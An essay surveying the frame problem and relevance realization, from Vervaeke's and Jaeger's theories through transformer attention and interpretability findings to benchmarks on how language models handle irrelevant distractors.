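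If any behaviour can be described afterwards as a shift in the balance between exploring and exploiting, no behaviour could refute the theory. To test it, researchers would have to measure the opposing processes separately and predict the result in advance. For example, they might predict that people with stronger inhibition of return notice more stray facts but take longer to finish a task. They could also build a system without opposing processes and see whether it copes with new situations equally well. If it did, opposition would be one way of realizing relevance but not essential to it.

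### Precision weighting

In 2022 Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and Vervaeke linked the theory to predictive processing, an account in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and responds mainly to prediction errors, the differences between prediction and input. A brain that responded equally to every error would be misled by noise, so the brain weights each error by its precision, an estimate of how reliable the signal is. Mathematically, precision is the inverse of variance, a measure of how widely readings scatter.

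In the simplest case, the brain revises an estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (observation − old estimate)

w = precision of observation / (precision of observation + precision of old estimate)

Suppose you expect your tea to be at 60°C, but it feels like 70°C when you sip it. If your expectation and your tongue are equally reliable, w is 0.5 and your new estimate is 65°C. If you burned your tongue yesterday and its readings scatter three times as widely as your expectation, their variance is nine times as large, so w falls to 0.1 and your new estimate is 61°C.

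Precision weighting therefore lets an agent ignore things to varying degrees. The interviewer in *Exploring the Mind* summarised the 2022 paper as proposing that trade-offs in this weighting are central to people's ability to ignore things intelligently. Jaeger and colleagues add that error dynamics are especially important in this version of the theory. An agent favours actions and strategies that reduce its errors quickly. It might lose interest in both a kettle it can already predict and a flickering lamp it will never predict, and turn to something it can learn about.

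This gives the opposing processes a common quantity. Modellers can compute it, and neuroscientists can look for signs of it in the brain, so the 2022 version is easier to test than the 2012 one.

Reliability is different from relevance, however. The kitchen clock gives very reliable information that the tea-maker doesn't need, and a faint smell of gas is weak evidence of a serious danger. A defender can say that the brain adjusts precision to the context, giving more weight to smells where a leak would be dangerous. But then the brain selects what is relevant through its grasp of the context and the danger, and the weight only reflects that selection.

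*Framing the predictive mind* considers the claim that relevance simply is precision weighting. Its author sympathises with the general direction of this work but doubts that predictive processing covers as much of intelligent behaviour as its proponents think. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) is more critical, and finds attempts to solve the problem with active inference inadequate as explanations. Active inference is a form of predictive processing in which an agent also acts to make its input match its predictions. The paper reaches the same conclusion about every other framework in cognitive science, which would include Vervaeke's.

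Jaeger and colleagues object more specifically that an agent can assign precision weights, or commit resources to one thing over another, only if it already has goals, and that neither the 2012 theory nor the 2022 one explains where goals come from. Vervaeke is a co-author, so he is criticizing his own earlier work. He and his colleagues say they want to ground the earlier accounts in biology, not replace them.

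### The argument from organisms

Jaeger and colleagues claim that every organism, including bacteria, realizes relevance and that no algorithm does. They start from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small worlds, where every problem is well defined, and large worlds, where most problems are not. They argue that organisms live in a large world, while an algorithm exists in a small one by definition, because its programmer has fixed which symbols it contains and what it can do with them.

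This is true of the symbols, but it doesn't follow that the programmer has fixed which problems can come up. A robot's camera has a fixed grid of pixels, but the picture can still show anything, including tablets in a cup. A human retina also has a fixed set of receptor types. Jaeger and colleagues add in a note that a program with several frames and rules for choosing among them just has one larger frame. A critic could describe a nervous system the same way, as one large frame that evolution and development have supplied.

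Jaeger and colleagues also argue that nobody can state in advance everything that might be relevant. A teacup can hold tea or pencils, trap a spider or prop open a window, and the list has no natural end. The relevant features share no defining property. An agent that tried to calculate where to look for them would face a regress like the one Fodor described for rules of thumb. They conclude that relevance realization cannot be completely formalized, and so cannot be an algorithm.

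Jaeger and colleagues are right about the list, but a system can respond to things that nobody has listed. An email filter trained on millions of messages will catch many new frauds, with some mistakes, although nobody described those frauds to it. Chow's reply to Fodor applies here too, because the regress ends as soon as something settles where to look without a calculation. Jaeger and colleagues explain bacteria this way. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its ancestors survived by doing so, and it does this without intending or knowing it. If an inherited habit can end the regress for a bacterium, they need a further argument that a trained habit could not end it for a machine.

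Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They ask why the world should be easier to formalize completely than mathematics. The comparison is suggestive at most, because Gödel's result is about proof, and a person who usually notices what matters in a kitchen isn't proving anything. Jaeger and colleagues allow that a program could imitate relevance realization, but insist that it would always miss some "semantic residue". Even if they are right, the program might still miss less than people do.

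### Goals and self-maintenance

The next part of the argument is stronger. Nothing can be relevant to a system for which nothing is good or bad. For example, what mattered to the teacup robot depended on its job.

According to Jaeger and colleagues, only organisms have goals of their own, and they have them because they make themselves. A living cell builds enzymes, the enzymes speed up chemical reactions, and those reactions supply the material for more enzymes and for the membrane that holds the cell together. Each component depends on others that the cell also produces. Biologists call this organizational closure, and the whole process of self-production autopoiesis. A candle flame also keeps itself going, but it doesn't make its own parts. If production stops, the cell dies, so it has at least one goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to stay alive. A reinforcement-learning program,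 by contrast, pursues a reward that somebody else defined. It also cannot perish or suffer damage, and in their view such a system has no reason to act.

This is a reasonable account of why anything matters to an organism, but it explains much less about how an organism finds out what matters. R1's own survival was at stake when it went to fetch its battery, and it still brought the bomb out on the wagon. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that R1 had only the goal its designers gave it. But a real fear of death would not have helped R1 realize that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb too.

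Where a goal comes from may also make little difference to what is relevant to it. When Daphne, the cardiologist who consults a junior colleague, treats her patient, the relevant facts depend on the patient's health. They would be the same whether she took the case out of devotion or because the hospital assigned it to her.

Moreover, bacteria, oak trees and cardiologists all maintain themselves, so self-maintenance can't explain why one cardiologist asks about a patient's history and another forgets to. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a bacterium acquires new responses only through evolution, whereas an animal with a more intricate internal model can be wrong about the world and revise the model from experience. This is a plausible explanation of the difference between the cardiologists, but it relies on models and learning, and computer programs have versions of both.

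Jaeger and colleagues reply that an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it continually change one another, so there is never a fixed set of options for an algorithm to search. They call this three-way process a "trialectic". For example, a bacterium may meet sugar and a toxin in the same place, and whichever way it swims, it then faces different opportunities and dangers.

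The biologist Robert Rosen argued that no algorithm can completely capture a self-maintaining system. In 2009 Matteo Mossio and colleagues showed that Rosen's own model can be simulated using a standard notation for computable functions. Jaeger and colleagues accept this result and agree with Mossio that Rosen's claim seems to miss the point, since for them the issue is whether life can be formalized, not whether it can be computed. But they deny that the result damages their own argument, because the simulation only repeats a calculation that refers to itself, while a cell physically builds the parts that build it.

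Jaeger and colleagues are right that a simulated cell does not feed itself. The disagreement is about whether finding what is relevant resembles digestion, which a computer can simulate without digesting anything, or addition, which any simulation actually carries out. They treat relevance realization as more like digestion, because they define it as part of how a living thing stays alive. If it instead means picking out the facts on which a good decision depends, it looks more like addition. A robot that left the bomb behind and saved its battery would have picked out those facts, whatever it was made of.

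### Could a machine run the same processes?

The 2012 mechanism doesn't rule this out. The program with the kettle and the cup is a crude example, and according to notes on Vervaeke's lecture in *Ep. 31*, people building AI already use strategies such as compression. Others have treated the theory as a guide for engineers. *Relevance Realization as a Solution to the Frame Problem*, a student thesis, uses it to compare four cognitive architectures, which are general designs for an artificial mind. *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind* extends the theory to animals that reshape the constraints on their own thinking, and draws implications for AI systems that learn by acting in an environment.

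In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2025) draw a different distinction between organisms and present AI. They argue that living things have to control the sensory consequences of their actions, which ties their models of the world to the body and its surroundings, whereas generative AI systems learn their models passively. This difference is substantial, but it concerns how a system learns and acts, and engineers can try to change both.

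Jaeger and colleagues would call any such success mimicry, and Jaeger (2023) applies the same term to language models in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. This makes it hard to tell what would refute their view. They sometimes seem to predict failure, as when they write that algorithms cannot solve problems that their rules have not "precoded (explicitly or implicitly)". Tests in unfamiliar situations could refute that prediction if both sides agreed beforehand on what counts as implicit precoding. If the claim is instead about what agency is, no performance could refute it, and a machine that was not an agent in their sense might still notice the tablets every time.

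## 2017 to 2026: how language models select what matters

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a design for machine translation, and most language models now use some version of it. A transformer selects relevant information from a text using a calculation called attention. The engineers who designed today's language models were not trying to implement any of the theories described above.

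A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises the vectors in a series of layers. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy". At first the vector for "it" is generic and carries no information about this particular class. Attention adds that information in five steps:

1. The model multiplies each token's vector by three grids of learned numbers. This gives the token three new vectors, called its query, its key and its value.
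2. The model compares the query for "it" with the key of each earlier token, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A large total means a good match.
3. It divides each total by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key.
4. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1.
5. The model multiplies each token's value by that token's weight, and uses the sum to update the vector for "it".

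Engineers write the calculation for all the tokens at once as:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables of the tokens' queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and QKᵀ holds a score for how well each query matches each key.

Suppose the tokens "class", "student" and "because" get scores of 2, 1 and 0, and ignore the rest of the sentence. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "class" contributes most to the new vector for "it". Dividing by √d keeps the token with the largest score from getting nearly all the weight. If each key has 64 entries, the scores before the division were 16, 8 and 0, and softmax would have given "class" more than 99.9% of the weight.

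Each layer runs many such calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads. A head can specialise, for example in linking verbs to their subjects. These roles emerge without anyone assigning them, as training adjusts the numbers in the grids until the model predicts text well.

### What attention leaves out

Attention selects among tokens already in the context, which consists of the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. If a prompt describes a teacup but never mentions the spoon in it, there is no spoon token to weight.

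The model's learned parameters can supply what the prompt omits. Each layer also has a component that transforms every token's vector separately, and training stores a great deal of knowledge in that component's parameters. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) studied the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with "8". The prompt doesn't mention a spider, but the researchers found a representation of "spider" in the model's middle layers. When they replaced it with the representation of "ant", the answer changed to "6".

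So a model can use a relevant fact that nobody stated. This prompt makes that easy because it can't be completed properly without identifying the animal, whereas nothing in a description of someone making tea shows that a spoon is missing.

Millière and Buckner write that attention weights "reflect contextual relevance". This fairly summarizes what training encourages, but a weight doesn't by itself show that a word matters to the answer. The weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is useful. A token with a weight of 0.67 contributes nothing if its value is a row of zeros. By the later layers, the vector at "because" may also contain information from "class", so a weight on one word can bring in information from another.

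An attention weight also reflects only what one head is doing. In a prompt about Dennett's robot, a head that handles grammar might put most of its weight on "wagon" to get a verb right, which would not show whether the model's plan took account of the bomb. A better test is to take the bomb off the wagon in the prompt and see whether the plan changes.

### Fodor's argument and neural networks

Fodor's argument against computational theories of thought assumed that a classical computation responds only to a representation's local form. A transformer doesn't fit this assumption. Attention mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's vector, so the vector for "tablets" in a sentence about heart medicine soon differs from the one in a sentence about Babylonian clay. How the model processes a representation can therefore depend on its relations to the rest of the text.

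One way round the argument was to let a program process its whole belief system each time, which seemed hopeless. Transformers come surprisingly close to doing that. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head compares about 500,000 pairs, and the model also runs every token through a large share of its learned parameters. Computer chips that do many multiplications at once make this affordable, whereas Dennett's R1D1 proved its implications one after another. The number of layers is fixed too, so the model never has to decide when to stop working on a token. (Hamlet's problem comes back for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since something has to determine when the writing ends.)

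A premise of Fodor's argument doesn't apply to language models, but that doesn't show that they do what he said minds do. A model can combine the tablets with the news that the neighbour is in Spain because both are in the context. It may still not weigh a new statement against everything stored in its parameters, or be able to tell which of two explanations would make the whole system simpler.

Philosophers argued about whether neural networks avoid the frame problem long before transformers, when such networks were called connectionist models. They seemed promising because, unlike classical models, they don't store facts as separate sentences to search through. In 1998, Pim Haselager and J. F. H. van Rappard were among those who held that the frame problem arises for networks too. Samuels's 2010 argument has a similar consequence, because if the hard questions about relevance arise for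 every theory of the mind, they arise for networks as well as for classical models.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had also posed a dilemma in 1988. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can understand "Paul loves Jerry", and they argued that a network either fails to explain this or explains it only by implementing a classical system of symbols. If it implements such a system, Fodor's premise about local form would apply after all.

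The evidence that Millière and Buckner review doesn't settle which side of the dilemma language models fall on. One transformer, trained on short symbolic programs, learned to follow chains of variable assignments with a procedure that worked for any variables. Language models seem to develop a similarly general procedure for syllogisms, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when a valid conclusion is unbelievable. Such overrides are a fault in logic, but they are closer to what one wants when making tea, because knowledge about medicine should be able to interrupt the routine.

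### Three readings of what the models do

On one reading, language models solve the frame problem by learning what matters in context. Training rewards a model for using anything in the earlier text that helps predict the next token, across trillions of words on every subject. Dreyfus's regress of contexts would then stop at a trained habit, as it may in people. Millière and Buckner call the objection that models only predict tokens a "redescription fallacy", because it mistakes the training objective for a full account of what the system does. They cite models that were trained only on sentences in which the subject stands next to its verb, but still made the verb agree with its subject when many words came between them. These models had therefore learned something more general than matching the verb to the previous word.

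However, what a model learns may be untidy. Researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal map of the board. When they flipped a square on the map, the model's next move was legal for the altered board. Later work suggested that the model built the map from many local rules, some of which conflict. Defenders of the learning view can accept this, since Chow's account of human heuristics is not very tidy either. But their view requires the rules to work in situations that the training text did not cover.

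According to a second reading, the models inherit their sense of relevance from the people who wrote their training text. Writers usually mention things because they matter. Someone who writes about finding heart tablets in a teacup will probably go on to say whose they were, and hardly anyone describes the colour of the walls while a bomb is ticking. Logicians had to exclude properties like Fodor's fridgeons by hand, but a language model learns from people who never found a use for them.

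Millière and Buckner describe a comparable view of meaning held by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald. On that view, language models are a cultural technology, and their words have meaning because they derive from words that people meant. Inheriting a sense of what matters needn't make it worse, since people also learn from others that stray medicine is worth asking about. Models would be weak on cases that nobody wrote down because they never came up or were too obvious to mention. Variations of familiar puzzles would be risky too, since the usual answer is so common in the training text. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

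Others think language models never face the frame problem, because the user has already framed the situation. A user who types a question has chosen what to mention, described it in ordinary categories and indicated what kind of answer they want. Before the model starts, the user has already done most of the work that defeated R2D1.

Jaeger presents the most radical form of this idea. He argues that algorithms exist in a small, fully defined world, and he applies this argument to language models. He writes that with only one frame and no way to switch, "nothing and everything is relevant at the same time". He regards the correlations that the models find, however subtle, as already coded in the data. He also lists seven characteristics of general intelligence and holds that only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning can be formalised. The other four are common sense, setting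 one's own goals, handling ambiguous situations and creating new representations.

The modest claim about prompts is more convincing than Jaeger's general one. A model handles "bank" differently in a text about rivers and a text about loans, which looks like switching frames in the sense that matters for behaviour. Jaeger would count both uses as parts of one larger frame, but that doesn't imply that a model will get anything wrong. The claim about prompts implies that a model will do worse as users do less of the framing.

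The three views make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes a test:

| Change to the test | If models learn relevance | If they inherit it from writers | If the prompt supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a detail that makes no difference | The answer stays the same | The answer changes if such details usually matter in similar texts | The answer often changes, because the prompt has presented the detail as worth mentioning |
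| Alter a familiar puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong | The model gives the new answer | The model tends to give the old answer | The model gives the new answer if the prompt draws attention to the change |
| Leave the deciding fact unsaid | The model usually supplies it | The model supplies it if people often write it down | The model rarely supplies it |
| Move the same problem to an invented setting | The model does about as well | The model does worse as the setting gets stranger | The model does about as well if the description is equally clear |

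No single test could settle the question, partly because more than one view may be right. A model could have a general skill at cooking and medicine, depend on memorised patterns in rarer subjects, and rely on the user's framing in all of these subjects.

### A workspace inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of selection. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used a method they call the Jacobian lens. For a token's vector at a given layer, they calculate how a small change to it would alter the vectors in the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts:

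J = average of (change in final vector / change in vector at this layer)

J is a grid of numbers. Multiplying a vector h by J estimates what h would usually contribute to the final layer, and the model's output step then converts that estimate into a ranking of words. The top-ranked words are those that h generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that a few of these word-linked directions can describe.

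The researchers chose these representations because the model could put them into words, and then found that it also reasons with them. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on 50 prompts that, like the one about spiders, leave a middle step unstated. Replacing that step inside the model produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time. Many different processes can use the same representation. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, its answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to fit. Replacements of this kind were less reliable overall, working in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.

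Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked it to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The most interesting result for the frame problem is that the task affects what enters the J-space. In one experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. It broke the lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked it for the length of a line in similar text, numbers appeared at twenty positions. The model used the count both times, but the count entered the J-space only when the model needed to report it or reason with it.

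Telling a model to ignore a concept can make the concept more likely to appear in its J-space. While the model copied an unrelated sentence, a concept almost never appeared there. It appeared more often if the instructions said to ignore it, and more often still if they said to think about it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of a workspace in the brain, describe a related experiment in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* A passage implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name a different country. When Gurnee's team removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, the model could still name the country on request, but it failed to avoid the name about five times as often. The model needed a representation of France to avoid naming it, just as R2D1 needed a representation of everything it ignored.

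### Is it the workspace that Shanahan and Baars wanted?

Shanahan and Baars proposed that many specialist processes work in parallel and compete for a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts the winner to all the others. Gurnee and colleagues have good evidence of broadcasting. In the middle layers, the next processing step amplifies J-space directions roughly ten times as strongly as random ones, and some attention heads specialise in passing J-space content from token to token.

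The J-space also has limited capacity, and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time. When the topic changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from it within a few words.

The evidence for competition is weaker. In one test, the researchers blended the vectors of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the representation settled on one of the two countries. Dehaene and Naccache, who had asked for evidence of such all-or-none entry, accept that the result points to limited capacity but find it unclear whether the limits resemble those in people. They also note that transformers largely lack the feedback loops that sustain the workspace in a brain. Gurnee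 and colleagues don't claim to have found the separate specialist processes that the theory describes.

Most of this work comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on another model. He describes the replication in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

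Shanahan and Baars didn't explain how a process could rate its own relevance, and Gurnee and colleagues leave the same gap. They write that they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space. They can show that a question about line length brings in the count, but not how the model determines that the count is needed to answer the question. A representation that enters the J-space also may not influence the decision. When the researchers made the model begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, yet the model went on to defend the choice in 88% of cases.

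In a further experiment, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. Before the user has asked for anything, "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" appear in the J-space. With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, the words are "safely", "safe" and "maximum". This counts against the idea that the framing comes entirely from the prompt, because the user presents the overdose as a success. But the warnings are absent at that point in the base model, which has not been further trained to be a helpful assistant. In similar cases, the base model tended to represent such reactions only once it began its reply. The further training therefore seems to have changed when the model represents the danger. Because that training relied on people's judgments of good answers, the result fits both the view that models learn relevance and the view that they inherit it.

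## 2023 to 2026: tests that mix relevant facts with irrelevant ones

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the relevant facts by adding an irrelevant fact, called a distractor, to a problem the model already solves and checking whether the answer changes. The prompt still contains everything the model needs, so if the model now gets the problem wrong, the distractor probably caused the error.

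### School arithmetic with something extra

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant facts to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The altered version adds that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. The answer is 24 in both versions.

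The full set contained 58,052 versions of 100 easy problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added, and models were tested on 4,000 of these. OpenAI's Codex, prompted to work step by step, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72% of the altered ones. It solved every sampled version of only six problems. That is a harsh standard, since the sample had about 40 versions of each problem, but it means that for nearly every problem some irrelevant sentence could lead the model to a wrong answer.

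Irrelevant sentences caused more errors when they resembled the rest of the problem. Codex solved 81% of the versions with a sentence on an unrelated topic, such as somebody's shoe size, and 63% of those with a sentence on the same topic. In one same-topic version, Maria buys a bar of soap that lasts two months, and her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one style of prompt, the model concluded that Maria bought soap every ten months.

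Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised its score from 72% to 78%. Sampling 20 answers and taking the most common one raised the score to 88%, so the model could often solve a problem that it got wrong on a single attempt.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant facts that look more like part of the calculation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

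| Model | Correct without the irrelevant clause | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and do not really reason. The kiwi mistake fits that explanation, because when a word problem singles out five pieces of fruit, the solution usually requires subtracting them. The mistake also fits the view that models' judgments of relevance come from the people who wrote their training text.

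But some of these problems might mislead a person too. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer, $60, ignores the donation, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Someone who assumed, as listeners normally do, that the speaker had a reason for mentioning the donation could easily do the same. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems.

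### What has improved since

Irrelevant facts mislead newer models less than they did older ones. In the table above, adding the irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 32 percentage points and o1-preview's by 15. The o1 models were early reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working at length before they answer. A year later, Gema, Hägele and colleagues reported in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) that newer reasoning models kept a high accuracy on Shi's problems, even when they reasoned for longer. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, since models trained after 2023 could have had those problems in their training data.

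Harder versions still caused errors in 2025, at least in models that don't reason at length. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, used a program to generate problems about the number of shops in different places. In a simple one, the Arts Campus has three supermarkets of one chain, the Science Park has one more than that, but of another chain, and the question is how many the Science Park has. A sentence about the Engineering Campus is the distractor. Because the program first lays out the problem as a network of quantities, it can add any number of distractors without changing the solution.

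On problems that needed five steps, xAI's Grok-3-Beta got every step right on 43% with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. By the same measure, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. The accuracy of final answers fell less. GPT-4.1's low score with a single distractor suggests that much of the difficulty came from the problems themselves.

Yang and colleagues got a more encouraging result by training copies of a small Llama model on different sets of these problems. A copy trained without distractors solved 82% of clean problems but only 36% of problems with distractors. A copy trained with many distractors solved 82% and 78%, respectively. The second copy solved only about a fifth of problems longer than any it had trained on, but it did nearly as well on them with distractors as without. So it had learned to ignore irrelevant sentences of this kind, and it struggled with the longer problems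 because of their length. This skill may not carry over to distractors like the one about kiwis, since the same program wrote the distractors for both training and testing.

### When more reasoning makes things worse

Gema and colleagues also designed problems on which longer reasoning makes models perform worse. They tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A typical prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange" and adds one to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities. It then asks how many fruits you have, and the answer is always two.

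With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the distractors were snippets of code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier when the distractors were mathematical. DeepSeek's R1, which is unrelated to Dennett's robot of the same name, had the largest drop. It answered each question five times. With five distractors, the shortest answer to each question was right 70% of the time and the longest 30% of the time.

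Long reasoning may not have caused that drop. A model already confused by the distractors may write more as a result, and R1's accuracy did not fall in this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. Opus 4's accuracy fell in both setups, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes.

The models' written reasoning suggests how this happens. A model starts with the distractors, considers the simple, correct answer, and then returns to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. It would have done better to stop at the simple answer, which makes this close to Fodor's "Hamlet's problem" of when to stop thinking.

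o3 had a different weakness. Gema and colleagues dressed up trivial questions as famous puzzles. One prompt states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Some models remarked that this looked like the birthday paradox and set about solving that. When the researchers added more distractors, o3 did better, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. It was good at ignoring stray facts within a problem but could mistake one kind of problem for another, which is the sort of failure Dreyfus had in mind when he wrote about contexts.

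In another task, some facts mattered more than others. The models had to predict 500 students' grades from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. When Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions followed hours of study less closely and sleep and stress more closely. Showing the model examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. Perhaps longer reasoning gives the model more time to come up with plausible explanations of how sleep and stress affect grades, which leads it to give them too much weight.

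*Lost in the Noise* (2026) adds similar evidence by comparing shorter and longer answers to the same questions on four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two of the benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. With distractors, they were less accurate on all four, for every model in the analysis. The method has the same limitation as the R1 result, since confusion could have made the answers long.

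### Moral facts buried in detail

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pick out the facts that are morally relevant to a decision. In ordinary life people have to judge for themselves which facts are relevant, whereas in an arithmetic problem no one disputes whether smaller kiwis should be counted.

They complain that most tests of moral reasoning pick out the relevant facts in advance. A typical test story leaves out irrelevant details, uses words like "steal" and "lie", and ends with an explicit dilemma, so almost everything in it matters. Somebody who comes across an injured person in the street has to respond to the injury and disregard the day of the week, the lighting and the person's clothes without that help.

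One experiment gave 12 published stories to six models and a group of lay people. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a judgment and identified what other information would be useful. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models did better than the lay people at picking out relevant features, and none did worse.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 unpublished stories in which irrelevant details surrounded the relevant ones. This time three models did worse than the lay people at picking out relevant features, and none did better. The models did about as well as the lay people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

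The differences are real but modest. Kilov and colleagues give each model a score, β, which translates into its chance of winning a comparison with a lay person's answer:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

A score of zero means an even chance of winning. At picking out relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 with the published stories and −0.35 with the new ones, so its chance of winning fell from about 53% to about 41%. GPT-4o had a 58% chance with the published stories but was no different from the lay people with the new ones.

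The comparison was also harder on the models than it sounds. For each story, the researchers chose the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain why the models fell behind in the second. Memory might explain part of it, because the models could have met the published stories in training but not the new ones. The experiment changed the familiarity of the stories and the amount of clutter together, and it can't separate the two. (Professional philosophers, who joined the second experiment, did no better than the lay people. Either noticing what matters morally takes no special training, or the people judging the answers couldn't tell.)

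More recent models seem harder to distract. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares the features that eight models listed for stories before and after researchers added morally irrelevant information. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same, according to an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. This is good evidence of stability but weaker evidence of good judgment, because a model that overlooked the most important feature both times would also count as stable.

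### Ten facts and a library

Shoko Oka, an independent researcher, set out to test the frame problem itself in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. The prompt asks the model to act as a guide in a city and lists ten facts:

- There is an old café on the street.
- A small car has broken down and is parked on the street.
- Children are playing in the square.
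- The windows of a distant building have started flashing.
- It is sunny, but light rain is likely in the afternoon.
- A shopping mall is giving out ice cream.
- An apartment building could collapse at any moment.
- Ambulances keep coming and going at a large hospital.
- Vehicle inspections are delaying trains at the station.
- Mimosa is in full bloom in a park.

A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to separate the facts that affect the route from those it can ignore, and then suggest a route. In a further question, the path near the café is closed and the trip includes a train journey to a museum.

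Oka gave this prompt five times to each of 13 models, one of them a compressed copy of another, and marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The other nine, all small models that anyone can download, averaged between 0 and 28. Oka concludes that certain closed models may be becoming able to give meaningful and stable answers to the frame problem.

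The scores support a weaker conclusion. GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own, and Oka accepts that somebody needs to check its marks against human ones. One of the six marking criteria was how well the model had optimised the route. But the prompt has no map and doesn't indicate where the library is or whether the unstable building is near the way there, so no answer could contain a demonstrably good route.

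A bigger problem is that the prompt removes most of the difficulty by listing the candidate facts and mentioning that the model can ignore some of them. A version of Dennett's bomb story in Oka's style would tell the robot R1 that the bomb is on the wagon, that the walls are green and that it is Tuesday, and ask which of these might affect its plan.

### Filtering and finding

All the tests described so far measure filtering, which means rejecting the irrelevant items on a supplied list, though some of the lists are long and some are written as stories. They don't measure finding, which means thinking of the items that belong on the list.

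A system can score highly at filtering and still fail completely at the frame problem as Dennett described it. With a perfect test for relevance, his robot R2D1 could have sorted ten facts about a city within moments, but it would still have failed in Dennett's story, where it had to produce the list of facts itself.

A low score isn't conclusive either. Mentioning a fact gives people some reason to think it matters, and distractors depend on this. A cook might get the question about the loaves and muffins wrong and still notice a smell of gas that nobody has pointed out.

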